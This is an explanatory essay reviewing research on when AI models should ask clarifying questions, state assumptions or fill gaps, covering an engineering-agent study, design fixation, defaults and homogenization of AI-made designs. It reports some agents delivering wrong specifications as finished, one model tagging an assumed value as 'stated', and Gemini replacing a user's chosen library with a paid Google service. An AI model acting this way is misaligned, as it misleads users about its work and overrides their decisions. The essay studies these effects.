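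On ResearchQA, the three research agents neither asked a question nor stated an assumption in 74% to 93% of responses. A dislike of interruptions also can't explain why models so rarely state their assumptions, since "I assumed a 3 cm top" takes a second to read and doesn't delay the work. The theory about single replies doesn't fully explain it either, because an answer with a stated assumption is still complete. Annotators may prefer answers that sound certain, or the agents may not have noticed the gaps.

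An experiment could separate the two explanations by having people bring their own design requests and rate the model after its first reply and again after they have used the finished design. They would need to be able to correct drafts as well as answer questions. If people rate questions lower at first but higher at the end, then ratings of a single reply miss a benefit that users value. If they still prefer the model that didn't ask, even after dealing with its wrong guesses, then the model's habit of not asking matches what they want. Researchers could then train two copies of the same model, one on each set of ratings, and see whether the copy trained on the later ratings asks more often.

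## Whether stating an assumption is enough to catch a wrong one

Stating an assumption seems to be a compromise between guessing and asking. The user gets a complete draft without answering any questions, and a note such as "I assumed a 3 cm top" should make them more likely to notice a wrong guess. In the decision rule above, the downside of guessing depended largely on how likely the user was to notice. The note works only if the model recognizes that it made a choice, the user reads the note, and the user can tell that the choice is wrong. If each of these happens 80% of the time, the note catches about 51% of wrong guesses (0.8³).

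### Fifty briefs for an engineering agent

In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (dated November 2026), Yang and Wang tested stated assumptions in topology optimization, where a computer calculates which parts of a block to fill with material. The engineer must first specify the block's size, where supports hold it, where forces push on it, and how much of it may be solid.

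Their system, AgenticTO, has a language agent turn a written brief into such a specification, which then goes to a solver, the program that computes the shape. Of the 50 briefs, 40 stated everything the agent needed and seven left out something that would change the design. The other three described impossible problems, such as an arm that had to carry a load while swinging freely on a hinge, and the right response was to refuse. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, and the researchers repeated some of them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They compared several conditions:

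- **Text only.** The model reads the brief and writes the specification directly, or refuses.
- **Must assume.** The agent builds the specification with software tools that report errors and draw the result. It may not ask questions, and must state any value it chooses.
- **May ask.** The agent has the same tools and can put questions to a simulated user.
- **Tags.** The agent must assume, and must also tag the source of every item as stated, derived or assumed.
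- **Tags, may ask.** The agent tags every item and may ask only about those it tagged as assumed.

The table shows how many of the 50 results were right and how many were wrong specifications that the agent delivered as finished. The rest were invalid files and mistaken refusals.

| Condition | GPT-6.1-Sol: right | Wrong but delivered | Questions | Claude Opus 5.5: right | Wrong but delivered | Questions |
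|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37 | 1 | – | 42 | 8 | – |
| Must assume | 44 | 6 | – | not tested | – | – |
| May ask | 50 | 0 | 59 | 46 | 4 | 7 |
| Tags | 42 | 8 | – | not tested | – | – |
| Tags, may ask | 47 | 3 | 6 | 47 | 3 | 5 |

With GPT-6.1-Sol, tools and the instruction to assume raised the number of right results from 37 to 44, but also the number of wrong specifications from one to six. Most of the improvement had little to do with filling gaps. Tools fixed eight results, and in six of these the text-only model had produced an invalid file, for example by describing a cylinder with no length. Sending the error messages back to the text-only model raised its score to 42.

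On the seven incomplete briefs, the tool-using agent that had to make assumptions was right only twice, and the text-only model once. The text-only model often refused these briefs, so the user at least knew that something was wrong. The agent delivered a finished specification for all seven, so the user had to rely on its note to catch a wrong assumption.

When the agent could ask questions, all 50 results were right. But 45 of its 59 questions were about briefs the researchers considered complete, and it asked at least one question on 26 of those 40 briefs. The researchers didn't check how many of those 45 questions already had answers in the brief. Claude asked no questions about the complete briefs, but it delivered four wrong specifications.

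### A bracket turned on its side

One of the incomplete briefs describes a steel bracket 160 mm long with an 80 by 80 mm end face. One end bolts to a gearbox. At the other end, two small lugs, one at the top edge of the face and one at the bottom, twist the bracket with a torque of 40 N·m. The brief labels the two directions across that face y and z but doesn't specify which is up.

In the stored answer, y is up and the lug centres are 64 mm apart, so each lug pushes with a force of 40 / 0.064 = 625 N. The agent that had to assume which axis was up chose the wrong one, so it placed the lugs on the other pair of edges and designed a bracket to carry forces there.

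The researchers then applied the intended forces to this design. It had effectively no material to carry them, so it deformed about a hundred million times as much as the right design. The figure is so large because the software gives empty space a tiny artificial stiffness.

AgenticTO had checked the specification against 13 rules before solving it. The rules require, for example, that the supports hold the part still and that every force acts on something. The bracket's wrong specification passed all 13, as did the other five wrong specifications in this condition.

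The bracket shows why such checks can't determine what the user meant. Because the end face is square, the agent's problem is the user's problem rotated by 90 degrees, apart from some solid lugs that the agent added. Rotation doesn't weaken the supports or unbalance the forces, so both specifications describe a valid bracket. Only someone who knows which way up the bracket goes can say which specification is right.

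To measure this more generally, the researchers inserted faults into correct specifications. The rules caught 145 of 148 faults of the kinds they were written for, such as a force of zero, but only 21 of 226 faults that changed what the user had asked for. They missed all 47 faults that reversed the forces and all 47 that changed the amount of material.

After solving, AgenticTO also issues a certificate if the calculation has settled and is accurate enough. The certificate doesn't show that the design is the intended one either. One of the impossible briefs puts a force inside a region that has to stay empty. When the researchers switched off the rules, the solver finished the calculation for this brief and certified the result.

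Some wrong assumptions did more harm than others. For a camera arm, the agent guessed the wrong direction for gravity, and its design yielded about 164% more under load than the correct one. The brief for a pump bracket said "Design it for the pump" without giving the pump's weight. The agent's guess differed from the stored weight, but this hardly affected the shape, because in this type of problem doubling a single load leaves the best shape unchanged. An engineer who later used the guessed weight to check the bracket's strength could still get a wrong result.

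### When every draft comes with a warning

The agent's closing messages listed the values it had guessed for all six wrong specifications. An engineer who read that z was up could have corrected the gearbox bracket immediately. But the closing messages for all 41 right specifications also mentioned assumptions, so an engineer could not tell from the presence of a note that a specification was wrong.

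The table compares four possible warning signs in GPT-6.1-Sol's specifications. The last column shows how often a user who investigated a warning would have found an error.

| Warning sign | Wrong specifications marked | Right specifications marked | Share of marked ones that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing message mentions an assumption | 6 of 6 | 41 of 41 | 13% |
| Notes inside the specification mention an assumption | 5 of 6 | 19 of 41 | 21% |
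| At least one item tagged as assumed, ignoring materials | 8 of 8 | 25 of 39 | 24% |
| Contains a number that can't be traced to the brief | 3 of 6 | 1 of 41 | 75% |

Source tags were good at locating errors. In each of the eight wrong specifications from that condition, the agent had tagged an incorrect item as assumed. But a user who relied on the tags would have had to check 33 of 47 specifications to find those eight. If the user also checked materials, the number would rise to 46, because the agent usually tagged a metal's stiffness as assumed when it had looked up the value from the metal's name.

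Tags also didn't make the agent more accurate. It got 42 results right with tags and 44 without, but a second run without tags got 42 right, so the difference may be due to chance.

The last warning sign, which the researchers tried afterwards, was any position or force that software couldn't derive from the numbers in the brief by simple arithmetic. This check raised far fewer false alarms but missed half the errors. It missed the one on the camera arm because the agent had used the force given in the brief and only pointed it the wrong way. It did flag the gearbox bracket, but because of the 625 N force, which was correct.

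Tags could also help an agent decide what to ask. When GPT-6.1-Sol could ask only about items it had tagged as assumed, it asked six questions, all on incomplete briefs. It still got three briefs wrong, including the gearbox bracket. In all three, it had tagged the item it got wrong as assumed but hadn't asked about it. The researchers didn't test a version that had to settle every important assumption before it finished.

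In these runs, six questions reduced the number of wrong specifications from six to three. Eliminating the other three took 53 more questions, or about 18 each. If a question takes a minute to answer, that is worthwhile only if a wrong specification wastes more than about 18 minutes. A bracket that can't carry its load probably does, but a slightly heavy one may not. The estimate comes from comparing separate runs, so it could easily change.

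A model can also mislabel an assumption as something the brief stated. For one of Claude's specifications, the brief said only that the material was steel. Claude entered a stiffness of 210,000 while measuring forces in kilonewtons, which made the steel a thousand times too stiff, and tagged the value as "stated". A user who checked only the values tagged as assumptions would have skipped this one.

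The study used a simulated user instead of people. This user could supply the missing fact even when none of the agent's options matched it, which a real engineer may not be able to do. A "wrong" result on an incomplete brief often means only that a plausible guess differed from an answer the agent couldn't see. The study had no condition in which the agent guessed silently, so it can't show how much stating an assumption helps.

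The right answers are open to dispute. Yang and Wang used Claude Opus 5.5 to draft the briefs and the stored answers, and this may have favoured Claude. They then judged the disputed results themselves, agreeing on 33 of 41, a kappa of 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement from 44 to 50 was statistically significant under one author's verdicts (p = 0.031) but not under the other's (p = 0.063). Only one author judged the disputed results from the conditions with tags, and he could see which condition each came from.

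### A choice that nobody wrote down

A model can't state an assumption that it doesn't recognize as one. Roland Leth, an app developer, describes such a case in *The model won’t question your premise* (2026). Leth used Claude Code to build a food diary that tries to identify which food causes a symptom. To test it, Leth ran it on generated diaries of imaginary people, each with a known trigger food, and measured how often it found the right food and how often it flagged a harmless one.

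In every diary, the culprit food made the person ill about half the times they ate it. The model had picked this rate, not Leth, and nobody had noted it down. Leth adjusted the app over six rounds of testing before lowering the rate to match the app's intended users, whose reactions are milder. The app had looked dependable until then, but at the lower rate it looked almost useless.

The more a food raises someone's rate of illness, the easier the effect is to notice. Suppose someone feels ill after 10% of meals anyway. If a food raises that rate to 50%, they would be ill after about ten of 20 meals containing it instead of two, and would probably notice without an app. If it raises the rate to 15%, they would be ill after about three instead of two, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

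This is one developer's report, and it gives no figures for the app's accuracy. The choice was also silent, so the report doesn't show that Leth would have missed a stated one. But it shows how a silent choice can become harder to spot over time. In later sessions, the agent found the 50% in existing code and built on it. As Leth puts it, such a value soon "starts looking like a property of the problem". An agent that tagged its sources in a later session might well have tagged the 50% as stated, because the value came from files it had been given.

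One remedy is to search the finished work for choices the request left open. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) describes a tool that uses a model to list every decision in a piece of code that the request didn't require, with a realistic alternative for each. When asked for a program that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target, GPT-4o wrote seven lines containing four unstated choices, including returning the positions of the two numbers instead of the numbers themselves. If the developer changes a choice, the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it.

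Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks with an average of 3.8 assumptions each. On the stricter of two measures, which required the tool to name the same decision as the reference list, its best F1 score was 0.66 out of 1. If it missed as many decisions as it wrongly added, it found about two-thirds of those on the reference list, and about a third of the decisions it listed were wrong. These tests measure how well the tool finds assumptions, but not whether developers then notice the bad ones.

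Even when a model states a choice, the user may not see what is wrong with it. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (2026), Leth describes another app, for which the model proposed storing the user's list of categories in the app's settings. Leth asked what would happen on two devices. The answer was that settings don't sync, so the list had to move elsewhere. Leth knew to ask from experience with apps that sync. A novice could have accepted "I stored the categories in the settings" but would probably have objected to "your categories will stay on one device". This suggests that a model should also state an assumption's consequence whenever the user may not be able to work it out.

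### Whether people read the note

There seems to be no published experiment that gave people designs containing a wrong assumption, stated the assumption to only some of them, and counted how many caught it. Researchers could adapt the set-up of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), in which people used a coding agent to write short Python functions. Each task had no defect, a silent one or a blatant one, and participants moved on once the automatic checks passed and they were satisfied with the code. Researchers could give half the participants a list of the agent's assumptions and compare how often each half fixed the silent defects.

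The closest evidence so far suggests that people often don't read what coding agents write. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), developers preferred checking the code to reading the agent's explanation of it. Those who had already used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, read the explanation after 18% of the responses that changed code, and the others did so after 35%. If people read notes about assumptions only 35% of the time, they can't catch more than 35% of wrong guesses that way. In the earlier example with a 120-minute loss, guessing would then lose about 16 minutes on average, while asking a question would take one minute.

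Developers may pay more attention to a short list of assumptions than to an explanation of code. They can also find some wrong assumptions by reading the code, but they may not read it closely either. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) reports preliminary results from software engineers who worked with a coding agent. The engineers concentrated on the steps that led to the correct output. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the program contained, and only half understood what the first function did.

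Users may miss wrong assumptions partly because they have too many items to check. AgenticTO can show every item of a specification as a card for the user to accept, edit or reject. When the researchers replayed the specifications from the condition in which the agent had to make assumptions, only 16 of the 436 cards needed a change. A person who has just approved dozens of correct cards may well approve a wrong one too. OpenAI fears the same will happen when models ask for too many confirmations.

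People seem to like being able to edit an AI's assumptions. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) compared an ordinary AI assistant for data analysis with two versions that let people edit its assumptions and planned actions. Participants said they felt more in control with these versions and found it easier to step in and correct the AI's mistakes. These are self-reports, so they don't show that participants caught more errors.

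The strongest evidence that thinking about assumptions helps comes from a writing experiment with 214 people, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). An AI system produced a plan and a draft for each task. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to answer short questions that made them identify the plan's assumptions. Others had to consider what would change if a key step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so users may not choose the check that helps them most.

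People in this experiment had to look for the assumptions themselves before they could continue. Someone who receives a finished table and a note about its 3 cm top can ignore the note. The note might even make them less careful. Ghosh and colleagues point to earlier studies in which explanations failed to reduce overreliance on AI and sometimes made it worse, because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system was competent.

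If people act on stated assumptions only when something makes them stop and think, stating an assumption loses much of its advantage over asking, because the user has to stop and think either way. Its remaining advantage is that the user can look at the draft while deciding. So a model could deliver the table design with a note about most of its choices, and ask the user to confirm only those that would be expensive to get wrong, such as the thickness of the top, before anyone cuts the wood.

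## Whether one finished proposal narrows what people explore

A note about assumptions can help users catch a wrong value, but even an acceptable value may stop them from looking further. Makatura and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model has this effect when it fills gaps confidently, though they didn't test this on users.

Researchers have since measured how an image generator affects designers' sketches, how closely websites built with the same AI tool resemble each other, and which software language models choose when nobody specifies it. None of these studies compared a model that filled gaps to an otherwise identical one that left them open, so they support the hypothesis only indirectly.

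### Copying from an example

Jansson and Smith (1991) were the first to demonstrate design fixation, which they described as "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what a designer produces. They asked student designers to come up with ideas for objects such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. All of them received the problem, and half also saw a picture of an existing solution.

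Designers who had seen the picture produced about as many designs as those who had not. But *Exposure effects in design idea generation* reports that, on all four problems, those who had seen it repeated its features unusually often. Some of these features were flaws that contradicted the brief, and designers repeated them even when told to avoid them. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether such instructions help.

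The group without a picture matters because people would draw some features anyway, such as a flat top on a table. The deliberate flaws matter too, since a designer may copy a good feature simply because it works.

### An experiment with an image generator

Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, adapted this method to AI. Sixty people with some experience of visual design had 20 minutes to sketch as many characters as they could for a kind and intelligent chatbot. All saw the same example character, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty worked without further help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney, an image generator that returned four pictures for each prompt. Everyone drew their own ideas on paper, and together they produced 277 sketches.

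The researchers used four measures:

- Fixation is the share of the example's 14 features that appear in a sketch. A sketch with seven of them scores 0.5.
- Fluency is the number of sketches a person made.
- Variety is the range of ideas a person covered. Two raters sorted all the sketches into 83 clusters of similar ideas. Someone whose sketches fall into five clusters scores (5 − 1) / (83 − 1), or about 0.05.
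- Originality is the share of the other participants who had no idea in the same cluster. If six of the other 59 did, the sketch scores 53/59, or about 0.90.

The table shows the estimates from the researchers' statistical models, with the fixation figures converted to percentages.

| | No support | Image search | Image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the example's features in a typical sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% |
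| Probability of fewer sketches than with no support | – | 98% | 76% |
| Probability of less variety than with no support | – | 92% | 86% |
| Originality (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

People with the image generator copied about one and a half more of the 14 features than people with no support. The evidence for this difference is strong. There is weaker evidence that they also made fewer or less varied sketches, and the loss of originality is small.

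Image search increased copying almost as much as the AI generator did, and the ranges of plausible values for the two effects overlap almost completely. The image search group also did somewhat worse on fluency and variety. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI pictures cause more fixation than other pictures. A user who looks through a furniture catalogue before designing a table might narrow their ideas about as much as one who asks a model for a picture.

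Part of the effect arose because people who were writing prompts and looking at pictures had less time to draw. Once the researchers allowed for this, the generator no longer seemed to reduce the number of sketches. Someone who asks a model to draw the next version wouldn't lose drawing time this way.

Midjourney made people copy an example it hadn't produced. Based on interviews and session records, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that fixation arises both when people write prompts and when they respond to the pictures. If someone bases a prompt on the example, the pictures will probably repeat some of its features. The researchers also describe *fixation displacement*, in which people stop copying the example and start copying the AI's pictures. The fixation score would miss this because it counts only features of the original example.

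Midjourney filled gaps in this experiment, because a prompt for a friendly robot leaves its shape and colour open. But the researchers compared people who had the generator with people who didn't, and those who had it saw four pictures per prompt and still had to draw their own designs. A direct test would give everyone the same model, which would return a finished design to half of them and the same design with the open choices marked to the other half. It would then count how many other designs each half considered.

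### Why other results point the other way

*Inkspire* (2025) describes the experimental findings on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues themselves mention earlier studies suggesting that the Creative Sketching Partner, an AI assistant that offers designers inspiration, helped people overcome fixation.

Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, since a model can broaden what each person considers while narrowing what a group produces. In a story-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who received ideas from a language model wrote more novel and useful stories than writers without them, and the least creative writers benefited most. But their stories were also more alike. For example, if a model suggests a story about a lighthouse keeper to someone who would otherwise have written about a lost dog, the new story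 may well be more unusual. If 50 writers get and use the same suggestion, however, they will all write about lighthouse keepers.

The effect may also depend on when people start using AI. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste*, cite a review that found AI made results more alike when it helped people come up with ideas, but largely did not when people had their own ideas first and used AI to refine them. A user who asks only for "a dining table" leaves both the idea and the details to the model. If the user has already sketched a pedestal table and asks only for dimensions, the model has less influence over the kind of table they get.

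When a design contains something the AI added, it can be hard to tell whether the user wanted it. *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) raises this problem for studies in which people design with generative AI. If a participant keeps a chart that the AI put on their screen, researchers can't easily tell whether the participant would have thought of a chart, preferred it to something else, or just left it there. The paper suggests that people may fixate on AI-made prototypes, but it didn't test this.

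### Why a proposed value sticks

A *default* is the value that applies unless someone changes it. A model that draws a table with a 3 cm thick top has in effect set a default, and the user may keep it even if they would have picked a different thickness from a list.

Users may keep a proposed design because changing it takes effort. To get a 5 cm top, the user has to write another message, wait for the new drawing and check that nothing else has changed. If the difference doesn't matter much to them, they may reasonably leave the top as it is.

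The 3 cm top may also influence users who do change it. In *anchoring*, people start from a number they have been given and adjust it too little. Even a user who is happy to send ten more messages might ask for "a bit thicker" and settle on 3.5 cm, when they would have picked 5 cm without seeing a draft.

Users may also read the value as advice. They may assume that the model chose 3 cm because it suits a table of this size, when it may only be a common thickness. Treating a value as advice is sensible when it comes from a carpenter, and it can be sensible with a model that knows more than the user does.

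These explanations call for different remedies. A slider that starts at 3 cm makes the thickness easy to change but still anchors the user. A note that 3 cm is merely common should make the value seem less like advice, but it doesn't make the thickness easier to change.

Defaults influence people's choices in many settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, defaults shifted choices by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If two options would otherwise be equally popular, this means about 63% of people choose an option when it is the default, compared with 37% when the other one is. The difference roughly matches the figure of 27 percent in a summary from Columbia Business School, where three of the four researchers were based. The effect varied considerably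 between studies, so the same figure may not hold for furniture.

Defaults seem to matter most when they go against what people would otherwise choose. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an earlier study in which 79% of people agreed to become donors when they had to choose for themselves, 82% when donation was the default, and 42% when non-donation was the default. Compared with having no default, the donation default raised agreement by three percentage points, while the non-donation default lowered it by 37. Similarly, a model's default changes little when it matches the user's preference, so the risk lies in wrong guesses.

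In the paper's own experiments, defaults had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. This suggests that a user who pauses over a draft may escape its influence, but only for choices they know about. More time won't lead someone to reconsider the inset of the table's legs if they don't realize it was open.

In these experiments, people chose between options that someone else had set up, and no language model was involved. A model's default may have more influence because it comes as part of a finished design, often with a plausible reason. *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how this could happen. Models produced a sparse layout for a Japanese website and justified it as a cultural preference, although Japanese websites tend to be dense with information.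 A user who knew little about Japanese websites would probably have taken the explanation as expert advice.

### Seventy-three businesses and about a dozen designs

The closest look at people accepting a model's defaults is a study by Boussioux and colleagues. Graduate students each built a promotional website for a different real business, including a taco truck, a yoga studio and a veterinary clinic. Their course recommended Lovable, a tool that turns a written description into a working website, though they could use others. Lovable produces a single finished design for each request, with no alternatives to compare. The students had a strong reason to look beyond the first design, because the grading rules rewarded original designs that avoided "generic AI aesthetics".

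Many of the 73 websites nevertheless looked alike. The researchers used an image-recognition model to measure how similar the pages were, and calculated an *effective number* of 12.0 designs. This is the result they would get if the pages fell into 12 equally common styles, with pages identical within a style and completely different between styles. Other methods gave figures as low as six.

The most common layout was a large banner above a grid of identical cards. It appeared on 21 sites, including those of two IT firms, a barber shop and a credit-card app. About half the sites used the same typeface, Inter, and over half used one of two typefaces for their headings. The kind of business explained only about a fifth of the variation in layout.

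Recordings of nine students suggest how this happened. Their first prompts all asked the model to build something. Only 11% of later prompts did, and more than half asked for a small adjustment, such as making the page more modern. Of the 440 judgments the students spoke aloud about the results, only 15 concerned originality. The students also voiced 38 wishes before typing, but included only 27 of them in their prompts. One wish they left out was to avoid AI-generated images.

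The students mostly refined the first page and seldom asked for a different one, which resembles what Makatura and colleagues feared. But there were few recordings, the researchers recovered only 25 prompts from them, and they had not finished checking the initial coding, which an AI model did.

The students also seem to have had no sense of how original their sites were. A student who sees only one website can't tell that 20 others have the same layout. When asked how far they, rather than the AI, had led the work, the students gave an average rating of 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. Both this rating (r = 0.06) and their satisfaction with the AI (r = 0.00) had almost no correlation with the measured originality of their sites.

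The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from the AI. All the sites were promotional pages, and the students shared an instructor, examples and grading rules. Earlier research also found that websites made without AI grew more alike after 2007, partly because designers used the same software components.

Boussioux and colleagues compare the 12 designs with an effective number of 21.6 kinds of business, but this comparison is also shaky. Partial similarity between designs lowers the design count, while the business count treats any two kinds as completely different.

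A proper test would have students build pages for the same businesses, some with Lovable and others with a template or by hand. To isolate the effect of filling gaps, the researchers could change only whether Lovable delivered one finished page or showed several pages first.

Other website tools seem to work much the same way. Shin and colleagues tried six of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Lovable, and all built a page from a single prompt. Some printed a plan first. Only Replit asked for more detail, and only if the prompt was too short.

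### How one default spreads across many users

A model that proposes the same thing to everyone can make designs more alike, even if most users feel free to change its proposals. Suppose a table could have one of four equally good leg shapes, and the model proposes shape A 90% of the time and each of the others 3.33%. Suppose also that users keep the model's proposal 80% of the time and otherwise pick one of the four shapes at random.

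The share of tables that end up with A is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.77.

Each of the other shapes ends up on about 7.7% of tables. The chance that two users have the same shape is therefore

0.77² + 3 × 0.0767² ≈ 0.61.

Users can choose freely throughout, and one in five uses that freedom, but most pairs of tables still match. If everyone had picked at random, 25% of pairs would match.

The result depends on how strongly real models lean towards one option. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to write the first code for several kinds of project, with 100 responses per model for each kind. Developers can usually choose between several libraries, or packages of ready-made code, that do the same job. For a program that uses a database, every model chose SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its responses. For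 a web server, the models used Flask in 88% of responses on average, and a newer alternative, FastAPI, in only 9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, chose FastAPI slightly more often than Flask.

The models also overused Python. In tests that specified no language, each model used Python for 90% to 97% of tasks. The researchers then described five projects for which Python is a poor choice because it runs too slowly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Six of the eight models used Python at least 96% of the time for a trading platform that had to react very quickly.

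When the researchers asked the same models which language suited each project best, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. A user who asked for a recommendation before the model started coding would usually have been given a different language from the one it used, which is a good reason not to treat a choice the model makes without being asked as its advice.

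Models' code also relies on some companies more than others. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write code for 30 purposes that require an outside service or library, such as recognizing speech or sending email. They measured concentration with the *Gini index*, which is 0 if all providers appear equally often and approaches 1 as a single provider accounts for nearly all appearances. The model in the leg-shape illustration would score 0.65, while the median score for the real models was 0.80. In speech recognition, more than 78% of the code used Google's services.

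Sometimes the models went beyond filling gaps and replaced a service that the user had already chosen. One of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to fix a bug in code that used a free speech-recognition library. The model rewrote the code to use a paid Google service instead.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their percentages are out of date. More recent figures suggest that models still have strong preferences, but that these depend on the project. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts in real projects without naming any tools. Its most common answer was to write the function itself instead of using an existing product, and this answer appeared in 12 of the 20 categories.

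Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports similar tests of Claude Fable, a newer Anthropic model. Fable chose Stripe every time it named a tool for taking payments, but in 13 of 20 categories its most common choice changed with the other technology in the project. When Fable built its own cache (a temporary data store), it always left a note naming Redis, an existing product, as a replacement. This lets the user learn about an alternative without delaying the work. Amplifying addresses these reports to companies that want AI models to choose their products, so independent researchers should check the figures.

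### Whether switching to another model helps

A user who wants a different design could ask another model, but this may change the form of the answer more than its content. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared answers from 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. For each of 25 features of a text, they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra).

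D_inter is the average difference between two models' answers to the same prompt, D_intra is the average difference between two answers from the same model, and D_random is the difference between randomly paired answers. If N is 1, switching models makes no more difference than asking the same model again. If N is 0, the two models' answers are as different as answers to unrelated questions.

N was 0.905 for overall meaning, so switching models added little, but it was only 0.341 for one measure of shared wording and 0.242 for the use of headings. The models mostly made similar points but worded and arranged them differently.

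Qiu and colleagues also compared models released between 2024 and 2026. Newer models gave more consistent answers to the same prompt, with less variation on 17 of the 22 features that changed significantly. But different models grew further apart on 14 of 21 such features. If designs follow the same pattern, people who use the same model will get increasingly similar tables, while people who use different models may get tables that differ more in some respects. The study covered written answers, and nobody seems to have repeated it with furniture or software.

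It also gives a reason to be cautious about automatic measures of similarity. One pair of answers scored as very similar (0.852) on the usual measure of overall meaning, but people rated their similarity only 2 out of 5. Boussioux and colleagues used a comparable measure for pictures of websites and hadn't yet checked it against people's judgments.

### When convergence is a loss

In the illustration, the four leg shapes were equally good, so nobody lost anything when 77% of tables ended up with A. Now suppose each user would have a favourite after seeing all four, and each shape would be the favourite of a quarter of users. As before, 80% of users keep the model's proposal without looking further, and the other 20% look at all four shapes and choose their favourite.

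The share of tables with A is still 77%, and two users still match about 61% of the time. But now only

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.40,

or 40% of users, get the shape they would have liked best. The same amount of convergence can therefore cost users nothing or leave most of them with a second choice. Counting how often designs match can't distinguish the two cases.

Making the model less predictable wouldn't solve this problem. If it proposed all four shapes equally often, two users would get the same shape only 25% of the time, but 40% of users would still get their favourite. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests having models answer as different people, such as a software engineer who collects stamps, to make their ideas more varied. This could help a company that wants its products to stand out or a group collecting many ideas. It would help an individual user only if that person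 shared their tastes, or if the user saw several results.

Convergence can also benefit users. Twist and colleagues point out that well-established libraries often make code more reliable and easier to combine with other code. If most bookshelves use the same size of screw, their owners can easily find replacements. A website that looks like its competitors may also please visitors, because people tend to prefer typical designs at first, though they can come to like unusual ones after seeing them repeatedly.

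Python is harder to defend for a trading platform that has to react quickly, as is a sparse layout for readers who prefer a dense one. These common choices conflict with something the user has said or would probably say if asked. The user may not notice, because the program runs and the page looks finished.

Researchers could measure the loss by showing people alternatives after they accept a model's proposal and counting how many wish they had chosen one. For example, Boussioux and colleagues could have shown each student three other website layouts for the same business and asked whether they still preferred their own. If nearly all did, the similarity between the sites would matter mainly to businesses that want to stand out. If half preferred another layout, many students would have missed a design they liked better because they accepted the first one.

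## Whether clarifying questions steer users too

A model that asks what a table should be made of, instead of drawing an oak one, can still shape the user's choice through the options it offers. People who have answered a question may also check the resulting design less carefully. Zheng and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with a model that asked questions, and also measured how the questions affected checking.

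### Plans with a planted mistake

Each of the 180 participants worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting an apartment or booking dinner for six. A written brief set three requirements for each decision and stayed on screen throughout. Half the participants sent a ready-made request and received a plan of about 200 words. The other half first answered two questions, each with two options, and then received a plan that followed their answers. The researchers had language models write the plans in advance so that both groups would read comparable text.

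For each participant, one of the three plans met every requirement and the other two each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for instance, the brief required installation within a week. The assistant might ask whether people wanted to fit the lock themselves or have someone do it. If they chose to fit it themselves, a flawed plan respected that choice but included a mounting bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Anyone who compared the plan with the brief could spot the delay.

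Each decision had three parts, and the questions covered only two of them, so the researchers could put a mistake in either a covered part or the uncovered one. The late bracket, for example, is in a covered part if the assistant asked about installation, and in the uncovered part if it asked only about the lock and guest access.

Participants then either accepted the plan as it was or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a follow-up request. They could earn a small bonus for careful answers, but the instructions never mentioned errors.

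### Less checking and more acceptance

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time evaluating it | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| Plans that led to a follow-up request | 54% | 40% |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
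| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All of these differences were statistically significant, though several only narrowly. People who had answered questions were more likely to accept both correct and flawed plans, but they could still tell the two apart about as well as people who had received no questions. The gap between their acceptance of correct and flawed plans was 24 percentage points, compared with 22 for people who had received no questions.

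After answering questions, people accepted 60% of the flawed plans when the mistake was in a part that a question had covered, but only 43% when it was in a part that no question had covered. People who had received no questions accepted 39%, so almost all of the increase involved mistakes in covered parts. Participants also named these mistakes less often in their follow-up requests (23% against 37%).

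Suppose a user asks for an outdoor table, and the model asks whether they want oak or pine. They choose pine, and the model designs the table with an indoor varnish that rain will ruin. If the result also applies here, the user is less likely to object to the varnish than if the model had asked about the shape of the legs.

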